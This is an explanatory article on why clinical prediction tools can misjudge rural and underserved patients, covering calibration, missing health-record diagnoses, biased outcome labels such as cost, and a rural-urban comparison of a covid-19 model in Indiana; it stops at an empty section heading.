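# Fairness and access in clinical prediction tools for rural and low-resource settings

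## What is a clinical prediction tool, and what changes where clinicians are few?

A clinical prediction tool is a formula or trained model that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a health outcome. Diagnostic tools estimate the chance that a disease is already present, and prognostic tools estimate the chance of a later event, such as sepsis, diabetes or a return to hospital. The simplest tools are points scores that a nurse can add up on paper. More elaborate ones are machine-learning models that run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and visits. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, but note that very few models of any kind reach routine use.

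*Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review by Brown and Davis (2025), reports that development has so far centred on urban and academic hospitals. A rural hospital or an understaffed clinic may differ from those hospitals in its patients, its records and how it can respond to a warning. Each difference affects a different step in how a tool works, so it helps to follow one tool from start to finish.

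### From a patient's record to a nurse's action

Readmission, a return to hospital soon after discharge, is a common target for prediction because it is frequent, costly and sometimes preventable. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a readmission model built at one Taiwanese hospital from 19,890 discharges in 2017 and tested on 21,081 discharges in 2018. The model uses five facts that staff know when the patient leaves: age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and destination (such as home or a care facility). A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, turns these into a risk between 0 and 1. The researchers then divided this scale using three thresholds, which are risks above which staff flag a patient for action, and each band of risk has its own proposed action.

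| Predicted risk | Share of 2018 discharges | Returned within 30 days | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.126 | 48.0% | 6.5% | Standard education, routine follow-up |
| 0.126 to 0.301 | 29.7% | 18.5% | Nurse follow-up, medication check |
| 0.301 to 0.775 | 17.7% | 47.3% | Case-management review |
| 0.775 and above | 4.5% | 81.1% | Review by a team from several professions |

The bands separate patients far better than the hospital's existing rule, under which 24.5% of flagged patients and 19.6% of unflagged patients returned. But the thresholds are the 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of the 2017 risks, so they divide up a workload. The scores did not change anyone's care, and nobody has shown that patients above a given threshold benefit from the action assigned to it.

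The label, meaning the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, was any return to the same hospital within 30 days. This differs from what matters to the patient, which is a setback at home that better care could have prevented. The hospital's data did not show returns to other hospitals, so a patient who fell ill again and went elsewhere counted as a success. The label also counted planned returns as failures. Of the 233 patients who died within 30 days of discharge, 128 had no recorded return before they died, so the data listed them as "not readmitted", like the patients who recovered. Leaving the deaths out made little difference to the results. An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly counted only returns on days 15 to 30, which gave a readmission rate of 9.7% instead of about 21% for the full 30 days. For rural patients, the missing returns to other hospitals could be the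 worst of these flaws, because someone who travels two hours to a regional hospital for surgery may well go to a nearer one when the wound becomes infected.

The last step is the action, which may not help even when the flag is correct. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, uses a readmission score to choose patients for follow-up after discharge. In *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, an observational study of its 21 hospitals in Northern California, 80,424 of 411,507 discharged patients (19.5%) were at medium or high predicted risk and were assigned follow-up. Kaiser Permanente called the results encouraging. Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In the University of Bern's *TARGET-READ* (2023), which enrolled 1,386 high-risk patients in Switzerland, 21% of those who received extra care had an unplanned readmission or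 died within 30 days, against 19% of those who did not. An ordinary readmission score estimates only a patient's risk, which is different from how likely the patient is to be helped. Escobar, Flagg and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, tried choosing patients by predicted benefit instead. Among 9,959 lower-risk Kaiser patients, the readmission rate was 7.7% with follow-up and 8.2% without, a difference that chance could explain.

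### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose 1,000 patients visit a clinic and 100 of them have a disease. The clinic's tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients with the disease, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves 80% of the patients without it unflagged.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

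The tool flags 260 people, of whom 80 are ill. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is therefore 80/260, or 31%. More than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, even though the tool correctly classifies 80% of ill people and 80% of healthy people. This is because healthy people outnumber ill people nine to one, so the 20% of healthy people wrongly flagged amount to 180, compared with 80 ill people correctly flagged.

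The positive predictive value therefore changes with the setting even when the tool stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of patients with ovarian tumours in which 26% of those at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at other centres. If both kinds of centre used a tool with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the proportion of correct flags would be 58% at the cancer centres and, as in the example above, 31% at the others.

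Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but adds false alarms. The LACE index, a widely used readmission score, adds up points for length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidities and emergency department visits, often with a threshold of 10 points. In *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients*, a study of 127,550 patients in Singapore, 16% reached that threshold. Of these, 18.4% had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of the rest. The split is useful, but most readmissions were among patients below the threshold because there were so many more of them. On these figures, the flag's sensitivity was only about 41%.

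### Good ranking, wrong risks

Discrimination measures how well a tool ranks patients by risk and, unlike sensitivity, does not depend on a threshold. It is usually reported as the C-statistic, the chance that a patient who has the outcome ranks above one who does not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes the C-statistic equals the AUROC, the more common name in machine learning. The Taiwanese model reached 0.816 on the 2018 discharges, but that figure depends heavily on easy cases. One diagnosis category consisted of planned admissions or discharges, and 74% of the patients in it came back within 30 days. When Po and colleagues dropped the category and refitted the model, the C-statistic fell to 0.726. In the full model it was close to guessing, at 0.539, among patients going to a care facility, compared with 0.825 among patients going home.

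Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if two of ten patients will return to hospital, a tool might assign those two patients risks of 60% and 50%, and the other eight risks of 45, 45, 40, 40, 35, 35, 30 and 20%. Both returning patients rank above everyone else, so the C-statistic is 1. But the ten risks add up to 400%, so the tool predicts four returns, twice the actual number. A nurse who calls every patient with a predicted risk of 25% or more would call nine. Halving every risk would leave the ranking unchanged but lower the forecast to two returns, and the nurse would call only the two patients who return.

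Something similar happened to EuroSCORE, a tool that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The C-statistic, which measures how well the tool ranked patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would not have noticed the growing overestimate.

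Two numbers summarise miscalibration. Analysts take the predicted risks, convert them to log-odds (the logarithm of the risk divided by one minus the risk), and fit a line to the outcomes that occurred:

log-odds of the outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

The ideal calibration intercept is 0 and the ideal slope is 1. Analysts often estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, and a negative value then means predictions are too high on average. A slope below 1 means predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to a real 25%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model of covid-19 deaths that had a pooled slope of 0.50 across 24 cohorts in 16 countries.

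The Taiwanese model had a calibration intercept of −0.117 and a slope of 0.974, both close to ideal, but it was tested at the hospital where it was built, one year later. External validation means testing a model on patients from a place or time not used to build it. A later year at the same hospital is a mild version of this test, and a new place is usually a harder one. Across 104 cardiovascular models, the median C-statistic was 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in new data, although Van Calster and colleagues attributed about a third of the drop to the new patients being more alike. Calibration tends to worsen more than ranking does. The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the outcomes observed in the new population, so it requires recorded outcomes from that population.

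### Who counts as rural

Whether a tool works worse for rural patients depends partly on who counts as rural. *Off the beaten path* (Childs, Boyas and Blackburn, 2022) found 33 definitions of "rural" in US federal documents. Researchers often use the *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*, in which the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service gives every county a number from 1 to 9. Codes 1 to 3 are for metropolitan counties, and codes 4 to 9 are for all others. According to *Rural Definitions* (Heppner and Stuhlsatz, 2026), a code 4 county borders a metropolitan area and has at least 20,000 urban residents, while a code 9 county has fewer than 5,000 urban residents and does not border a metropolitan area.

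Brown and Davis put the population of counties coded 4 to 9 at about 43 million. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications* gives 46 million for nonmetropolitan counties in 2020, which should be the same group. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has a wider definition that covers about 56 million people. It comes from a rule on ambulance payments and uses census tracts, which are much smaller than counties. CMS's *Ambulance Archive, COVID-19 Information, & Legacy Files* classifies any tract with a commuting code of 4 or above as rural. The Census Bureau uses housing and population density and counts 66.3 million people as rural.

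These definitions differ in which people they count as rural, as well as how many. Most people the Census counts as rural (56%) live in metropolitan counties, and 36% of people in nonmetropolitan counties live in places the Census counts as urban. Heppner and Stuhlsatz use the example of San Bernardino County, California, where a single county code covers part of the Los Angeles urban area in one corner and rural tracts elsewhere.

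Sorting patients by county code can hide part of the gap in a tool's performance between rural and other patients. Suppose that a tool catches 60% of ill people in Census-rural areas and 80% of ill people everywhere else, and that illness is equally common in both. Using the Department of Agriculture's population figures, an analyst who sorts patients by county code would find a sensitivity of about 67% in nonmetropolitan counties and 77% in metropolitan ones. The measured gap would be about 10 percentage points, half the true gap, because each group would contain many people who belong in the other.

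The choice of rurality classification may matter less than this suggests. In *Conceptualizing rurality*, James, Brindley and colleagues (2022) compared US death rates from 1968 to 2020 under three classifications and found the same widening rural disadvantage in each. But all three classify by county and use the same federal line between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan areas, so the comparison could not reveal a loss of the kind just calculated. Studies of prediction tools define rurality even less consistently. Of the 14 predictive-model studies that Brown and Davis reviewed, 10 applied some definition of rurality, and several of those used whether the site was a federally qualified health center. That status marks a disadvantaged community, and many city clinics hold it.

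### What rural America shares with clinics in poor countries

A low-resource setting is a place short of clinicians, equipment, money or data, in a rich or a poor country. Many rural places qualify, but so does an understaffed city clinic, and a well-funded rural hospital may not. In rural America, Brown and Davis describe too few general practitioners and specialists, and hospitals closing at an alarming rate. Half of the 26 studies in their review named scarce or unreliable data as an obstacle, and eight named a lack of data-science expertise. Clinics in poor countries commonly face the same shortages, often more severely. In both places, patients may travel far and arrive late, and their records may be missing diagnoses because no clinician was there to make them.

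Rural American hospitals and clinics in poor countries differ at least as much as they resemble each other. A rural American hospital is part of a rich country's health system. It uses the same diagnostic codes as the city hospital where a tool was developed, usually has an electronic health record, and can transfer a patient to a specialist, if slowly. Many clinics in poor countries keep paper registers, cannot run the laboratory tests that a tool needs as inputs, and have no specialist within reach. A fever also has different likely causes where malaria is common than it does in Kansas. Good performance in rural Kansas is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work in rural Malawi.

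### Three separate problems

Prediction tools can fail patients in such places in three ways. First, the predictions may be worse for some patients, because the tool is poor at ranking them by risk or because it overestimates or underestimates their risk. Second, a hospital may have no tool, or may lack the analysts and data to find out whether its tool works there. Third, the predictions may be sound, but the clinic may be unable to act on them. In the earlier example, 80 of the 260 people flagged are ill. A nurse with time for 50 visits, and only the flag to go on, would reach about 15 of those 80.

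These problems need different remedies, and solving one can leave the others unsolved. Recalibrating the tool may correct its risk estimates, but the nurse can still make only 50 visits. A second nurse would double the number of visits, but if the tool underestimates the risk of patients who live far from the clinic, they will still be left off the nurses' list.

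## Why does a model trained on well-served patients misjudge the underserved?

A prediction model learns from past records which facts about a patient tended to accompany the recorded outcome. Its estimates go wrong for a new group if those facts relate to the outcome differently in that group, if clinicians never recorded them, or if the recorded outcome is a poor proxy for the one that matters. All three problems can occur at once for people who see few clinicians, and researchers can seldom separate them cleanly using real data.

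### Too few patients like them

Fitting a model minimizes its average error over the training data, so a small group has little effect on the result. Suppose that breathless patients who see a doctor regularly have a 30% risk of heart failure, while those who live far away and come in only when very ill have a 60% risk. If the people from far away make up 5% of the breathless patients, a model that cannot tell the groups apart will predict a 31.5% risk for everyone (0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 60%). That is close to the true risk for most patients but about half the true risk for the distant ones, and this error barely changes the overall accuracy that the developer sees.

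A variable for distance would let the model separate distant patients from nearby ones, but its estimate for the distant patients would then rest on very few cases. If they make up 5% of a training set of 10,000, that is 500 people, and if 2% of them have the outcome, the model has ten cases to learn from.

*Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data* (2020), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises a review by Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz of five years of articles on deep-learning models for diagnosis. Of the US studies with a traceable location, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients from those states only. Thirty-four states supplied no patients. These figures are several years old and are broken down only by state. California has remote rural counties as well as Los Angeles, so the figures show that the data were concentrated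 but not how many rural patients were included. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* reports that across 7,314 studies of medical AI worldwide, 40.8% of the datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China, leaving less than half for all other countries combined.

*Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* (Obra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey, covering all 690 instruments listed in March 2023 on MDCalc, a website where clinicians look up scores and calculators. Half of the instruments were developed on groups of 853 patients or fewer, and the smallest group had five. Of the patients, 73% were White and 55% were male. The geographic figures (52% in North America, 31% in Europe) describe the researchers who built the instruments. The patient data cover race and sex but not where people lived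 or how often they saw a doctor, so the survey cannot show whether the concentration that Kaushal found has eased.

A tool developed on patients typical of one place can misjudge patients elsewhere. Obra and colleagues give the example of the Kruis score for irritable bowel syndrome, which was developed on a group with more women than men. That fits Western countries, where the condition is more common in women, but in Asia it is about equally common in both sexes.

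Unequal numbers do not always produce unequal accuracy, though. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* tested models for three respiratory conditions separately on richer and poorer patients. The models for asthma and allergic rhinitis performed about equally well in both groups, while the model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was more accurate for richer patients. The whole dataset had only about 300 patients, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

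### Illness that nobody wrote down

A training set may include many underserved patients but little information about each of them. A diagnosis enters the electronic health record only after a patient has reached a clinician, the clinician has recognised the illness and someone has entered the code. Distance, cost or a shortage of staff can prevent any of these steps, and most models treat a missing diagnosis as absence of the disease.

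Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this effect by simulating gaps in real health records to imitate different levels of access to care. Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, reports that the gaps harmed predictions more for Black patients than for White patients, including predictions of future hypertension and diabetes. Because the researchers created the gaps, they knew exactly what was missing, which nobody knows in ordinary records. But they also chose the pattern of the gaps, so the size of the effect depends on how closely that pattern resembles real life.

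In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied real gaps in care using All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health programme that links volunteers' survey answers to their health records. They included the 134,513 participants who had answered questions about access to care. People who reported no trouble paying for care and no delay in getting it over the past year had what the researchers call standard care. Of all participants, 42.9% had cost-constrained care, meaning they had trouble affording it, and 34.6% had delayed care, for reasons such as out-of-pocket costs, nervousness or being unable to take time off work. Many people were in both groups.

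The participants had also listed their own medical conditions, which the researchers checked against the EHR. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people with poor access of either kind. The differences were modest. Among people who said they had depression, the EHR lacked the diagnosis for 64% of those with poor access and 60% of those with standard care. For hypertension, the figures were 47% and 41%. The EHR lacked an average of 2.0 diagnoses per person in the poor-access group and 1.7 in the standard group, but people with poor access also reported more conditions that could be missing.

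The rates may be high in both groups because All of Us holds records only from participating clinical sites, so a diagnosis made elsewhere counts as missing, and because Zink and colleagues treated patients' own reports as correct.

They then built a model to predict which of 52,046 people with no recorded type 2 diabetes would have it in their records within two years. Its inputs were diagnoses, test results, counts of procedures and medications, and basic demographics, all from the EHR. The model was a logistic regression that drops weak predictors, and its C-statistic was 0.754. It flagged everyone whose predicted risk was above a single threshold, chosen to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

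| Access to care | People | Average age | New diabetes recorded | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23,705 | 58.3 | 0.6% | 66.4% |
| Cost-constrained | 22,822 | 49.9 | 0.7% | 58.2% |
| Delayed | 18,626 | 45.4 | 0.7% | 57.0% |

So the model missed about 43 of every 100 new cases among people with delayed care, compared with 34 among people with standard care.

This gap is hard to interpret. The C-statistics did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is no firm evidence that the model was worse at ranking people with poor access. People with delayed care were also 13 years younger on average than people with standard care, and a model that uses age will usually predict a lower risk of diabetes for younger people. If everyone has the same threshold, the age difference alone would put more of their cases below it, even if their records were perfect.

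The number of cases is also small. The percentages in the table imply roughly 140 new cases with standard care and 130 with delayed care. An ordinary calculation from those counts gives each sensitivity a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so chance alone could produce the 9.4-point gap. The published margins are under one point, which is hard to reconcile with so few cases.

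Zink and colleagues found better evidence that the missing records matter when they added the self-reported conditions to the model's inputs. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, or about 18 more people out of roughly 160, and the gap with standard care shrank or vanished. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, also rose, so the model was not simply flagging more people. Age cannot explain the rise, because both versions were tested on the same people. Adding an indicator for who had standard care, without any medical information, helped much less. It slightly improved results for the delayed care group and did not change the C-statistic.

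Most clinics do not have such survey answers. Patients can also report only illnesses that have been diagnosed, so the remedy does not help someone with undiagnosed diabetes. Clinicians' written notes are another possible source of data. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a scoping review, describes a language-processing model that found vital signs in free text and reduced missing values by 31%.

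Zink and colleagues measured access to care, not rurality, so they count someone who drives two hours to each appointment but never puts one off as having standard care, but not a city resident who cannot afford a prescription. The same scoping review describes two studies of bias by place of residence. In one, researchers used zip-code information to rebalance 19,367 records and found no significant change in performance.

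A much smaller study, which helps explain why records are thin, examined two models that predict asthma attacks in children at a Mayo Clinic practice in Minnesota. It is one of 17 US studies of low-income patients reviewed by Razzano (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. The researchers ranked families by the size and value of their homes. They compared the models' balanced error rate, which averages the share of attacks missed and the share of false alarms. The rate for children in the lowest quarter was 1.35 times the rate for other children with one model and 1.25 times with the other.

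Two health systems provide nearly all the care in that county, so records held elsewhere are a less likely explanation there than in All of Us. Yet asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorer children in the group used to train the models, compared with 24% of the rest. Razzano's summary describes these as children with missing records, but the figures cover only asthma severity. The numbers of children who had attacks are very small. The first model correctly flagged 3 of the 8 poorer children who had attacks and 17 of the 29 others, so two more correct flags among the poorer children would have closed the gap.

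### How a label can hide the error

Zink and colleagues could not check whether their outcome labels were right. Their model predicted whether a participant's electronic health record would show a diabetes diagnosis, so a participant who developed diabetes but never had a blood test was labeled as not having it. If the model also predicts no diabetes for that person, the error is scored as a correct prediction.

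Suppose that 100 people develop diabetes in each of two groups of 1,000, one well-served and one underserved. Clinicians diagnose nearly all of the cases in the well-served group but only 60 in the underserved group.

| | Well-served | Underserved |
|---|---|---|
| Develop diabetes | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 95 | 60 |
| Diagnosed and flagged | 76 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed but flagged | 1 | 4 |
| Sensitivity measured against the records | 80% | 80% |
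| True sensitivity | 77% | 52% |

The model finds 77 of the 100 cases in the well-served group and 52 of the 100 in the underserved group. An analyst who compares its flags with the records will conclude that it treats the groups equally, because its sensitivity among recorded cases is 80% in both (76 of 95 and 48 of 60). Checking calibration won't reveal the problem either. An average predicted risk of 6% in the underserved group would match the 60 recorded diagnoses exactly, although the true rate is 10%.

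Missing diagnoses do far more harm here than they would if they were randomly distributed, because people who rarely see a clinician lack both a diagnosis to serve as a label and most of the test results and earlier diagnoses that would raise their predicted risk. If the model flagged the 40 undiagnosed people in the underserved group as often as the diagnosed ones, it would catch 32 of them, and its true sensitivity would match the measured 80%. A larger dataset of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but leave the error in place. Detecting the error requires a measurement that does not depend on who came to the clinic, such as a blood test for a random sample of residents.

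Follow-up can distort labels in a related way. Obra and colleagues found that 177 of their 690 instruments (26%) define the outcome partly by what happened to patients after the first visit. For 70 of these, at least some of the follow-up required a telephone call or another visit. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, excluded patients they could not reach. People without a reliable phone or transport are probably overrepresented among those patients, and are then missing from both the tool's development and its accuracy figures. Obra and colleagues call this a potential source of bias because they did not measure whether the instruments perform worse for such patients.

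### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label can also be recorded perfectly and still be the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need.

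The study used the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was fair when judged by cost but not when judged by health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

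Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that accurately predicted their costs underestimated their illness. Doctors could review the patients the algorithm referred to them, but this did little to correct the error. Of the patients who eventually enrolled in the care management program, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

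To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. One predicted avoidable costs, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
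| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, to 26.7%, but made the model worse at forecasting spending. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate calculation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. That calculation uses patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict, so 26.7% is a better guide to what changing what the model predicts can achieve.

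The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients and found the same bias: at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The manufacturer and the researchers then began working together on a better label for a future version. The 84% measures a change in how a model ranks past patients, not whether anyone received better care. Later research has extended the argument beyond race and cost. Zink and colleagues asked patients directly about access, which earlier work had inferred from race or insurance, and Obermeyer worked on the 2025 survey of MDCalc instruments, which considers how developers define outcomes.

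Obermeyer and colleagues list geography and transport among the reasons poor patients may get less care than they need, but they did not test either. The argument applies to rural patients who use less care because it is far away only if these patients cost less than equally ill urban patients. Comparing total spending cannot establish this. In the 2019 data, Black patients cost more than White patients overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540) but less than White patients with the same burden of illness.

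Distance probably lowers some costs and raises others. A skipped check-up saves money this year, but the hospital stay it might have prevented costs far more later, and a model trained on cost would then rank that patient highly. The bias should therefore be strongest for illnesses that cost little for years when untreated, such as high blood pressure. It may be weak, or even reverse, for illnesses that soon lead to an emergency.

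Replacing cost with a count of chronic conditions as the label is less certain to work for rural patients. It worked in the study because all the patients had insurance and a primary care doctor, so many of their conditions had been recorded. Suppose a city patient and a rural patient each have four chronic conditions. The city patient has all four on record and receives care costing $10,000 a year, while the rural patient has two on record and receives care costing $6,000. A cost label puts the rural patient's need at 60% of the city patient's, but a count of recorded conditions puts it at 50%, so changing the label would make the underestimate worse. Emergency visits and hospital stays may be a better label for such patients, since severe illness tends to lead to hospital care even for people without a regular doctor, but the data must then cover every hospital they might use.

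### Local habits that look like signs of disease

Medical records describe what clinicians did as well as what patients had. Doctors order a test because they suspect something, so a model can learn from the fact that a test was done, even if the result is normal. What the model learns this way depends on the habits of the hospital that supplied the data.

At a hypothetical city hospital, 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis, and here they order it for 40 of those 50 patients and 95 of the other 950. A model given only whether each patient was tested would estimate a 30% risk of sepsis for tested patients (40 of 135) and a 1.2% risk for untested patients (10 of 865).

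The same model would underestimate untested patients' risk at a rural hospital whose laboratory closes at night. Sepsis is just as common there, but doctors order the test for only 20 of the 50 patients who have it and 38 of the 950 who don't. The model still gives every untested patient a risk of 1.2%, but their true risk is 3.2% (30 of 942), and they include most of the hospital's sepsis cases. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the model would instead overestimate risk, putting it at 30% for all 1,000 patients, six times the true rate.

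Treatment also affects the data a model learns from. In some hospital data, pneumonia patients with asthma appeared less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A low risk estimate is correct for a hospital that does this, but at a small hospital with no intensive care unit, it could lead staff to keep a patient who needs an urgent transfer.

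A model can misjudge underserved patients by relying on patterns that are real at the hospital where it was trained but don't hold elsewhere. Removing those patterns lowers its accuracy at the original hospital. Adding a new hospital's records to the training data often restores accuracy there, but the model may fail again at a third.

The same diagnostic code may mean different things in different places. *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (MGH CLAI, 2025) reports a Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory's analysis of 17 dementia codes in Medicare hospital claims from more than 3,000 US counties between 2016 and 2018. Codes for unspecified dementia appeared in over 75% of dementia hospitalisations. Patients' codes tended to become vaguer over time, so someone with a specific Alzheimer's code at one stay might have only "unspecified dementia" at a later one. Coding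 patterns differed more from the national pattern in counties with more rural residents, more Medicaid-eligible patients, or more Black or Hispanic dementia patients. The researchers' statistical model accounted for 38% of the variation between counties.

A diagnosis code that follows a brain scan and a specialist's examination gives a prediction tool stronger evidence than the same code from a hurried emergency visit. The county study does not show how much stronger, because it compared patterns of codes with one another and not with patients' actual diagnoses. A county's codes can also differ from the national pattern without being less accurate, especially when the national pattern is itself mostly vague. MGH CLAI illustrates the danger with a hypothetical dementia model that is moved from Boston to rural Mississippi.

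The laboratory's proposed correction deserves some caution where underserved patients are concerned. Its Signal Fidelity Index scores each patient's record on six features, including how specific the codes are, whether they stay consistent between visits and whether the medications match the diagnoses. The correction then scales the patient's predicted risk:

corrected risk = predicted risk × [1 + α × (patient's index − reference index) / reference index]

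Here α sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers' best value for dementia was 2.5. The method improved predictions for six conditions, but all of the tests used synthetic records. The formula lowers the predicted risk of anyone whose index is below the reference. With α at 2.5, an index 20% below the reference cuts the predicted risk in half, and an index 40% below reduces it to zero. This is sensible if a poor record usually means that a healthy person received a doubtful diagnosis. But a person with dementia who lives hours from the nearest specialist would also be expected to have vague codes, visits only to the emergency department and no dementia medication. If that person's index is 20% below the reference, the correction lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 10%, and a clinic with a 15% threshold takes them off its list.

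## How much worse do the tools perform for rural patients in rich countries?

Few researchers have checked whether prediction tools do worse for rural patients, though there are good reasons to expect it. Brown and Davis searched three databases for work on AI in US rural health from January 2010 to April 2025. They screened 2,601 records and included 26 studies, 12 of which dealt with databases and other infrastructure. Of the 14 on predictive models, one tested a model on patients from a new place and two put a tool through a clinical trial. Nine tested their models on patients set aside from the same data or on later patients from the same source, and two did no testing.

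Only two of the 14 studies compared rural and urban results within the same data. One forecast which West Virginia counties would see covid-19 infections rise, a task for a public health department rather than a clinic. Brown and Davis report that where a difference was statistically significant, the models did better in urban populations. For predictions about individual patients, that finding comes from one study.

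The search may also have missed useful evidence. It relied on terms such as "rural health", which could easily exclude a large validation study that mentions small hospitals only in one row of a table.

### A covid-19 model in Indiana

The one direct comparison among patients comes from Indiana, where a statewide exchange pools records from 93 hospitals. In *Predicting COVID-19–Related Health Care Resource Utilization Across a Statewide Patient Population*, Kasturi, Park and colleagues (2021) used these records to build two models that predict whether a person with covid-19 will be hospitalized, one for the first week after diagnosis and the other for the first six weeks. Of the 96,026 patients, 80.2% lived in urban areas and 17.5% in rural ones. The researchers set aside a fifth of the patients to test the models.

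| | First week | First six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Rural patients who went into hospital | 19.4% | 24.2% |
| Urban patients who went into hospital | 19.3% | 23.3% |
| Sensitivity, all patients | 52.5% | 52.6% |
| Positive predictive value, all patients | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| C-statistic, all patients | 0.887 | 0.862 |
| Sensitivity, rural against urban | Lower | Lower |
| Positive predictive value, rural against urban | No significant difference | No significant difference |
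| C-statistic, rural against urban | No significant difference | Lower |

The study's abstract reports a sensitivity of about 90%, but its results show about 53%, so both models missed almost half of the patients who were admitted to hospital.

The article's subgroup tables show which group did better but not by how much, though the size of the test group gives a rough minimum for the gap. The test group would have included about 650 rural and 3,000 urban patients who were admitted to hospital in the first week. With those numbers, a difference in sensitivity of less than about 4 percentage points would not have been statistically significant. The first-week model therefore probably identified around 53 of every 100 urban patients who were admitted and no more than about 49 of every 100 rural ones.

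Rural and urban patients were hospitalized at almost the same rate, and flagged patients were about as likely to be hospitalized in either group. The model's lower sensitivity for rural patients therefore means that it flagged a smaller share of them. For the first week, there is no firm evidence that it ranked rural patients worse, so it is more likely that its risk estimates for those who were later hospitalized were too low to reach the threshold. Zink and colleagues found a similar pattern among Americans with poor access to care. The gap arose even though both Indiana models included rural or urban residence as an input.

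Thin medical records could explain this pattern, but so could other differences between rural and urban patients. Sensitivity was highest for Black patients and lowest for White patients, perhaps because a third of Black patients were hospitalized in the first week, compared with only 17% of White patients. Rural Indiana has a larger share of White residents than the state's cities, so this racial difference may account for part of the rural gap. Kasturi and colleagues did not compare rural and urban patients of the same race or age.

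Using hospital admission as the label may also have affected the results. A doctor may admit a patient with mild illness who lives an hour away, because that patient cannot easily come back if things get worse at night. A model that uses only signs of severe illness will miss this admission, and the miss will be counted as an error even though the patient was not in danger.

The study's design probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The exchange held records for 230,981 people with covid-19, but the researchers dropped more than half of them, mostly because their only record was a positive test. Some of these people lived in other states. Others were Indiana residents who had no other contact with hospitals in the exchange, and these are the people about whom a model has the least data.

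### Rural hospitals with no urban comparison

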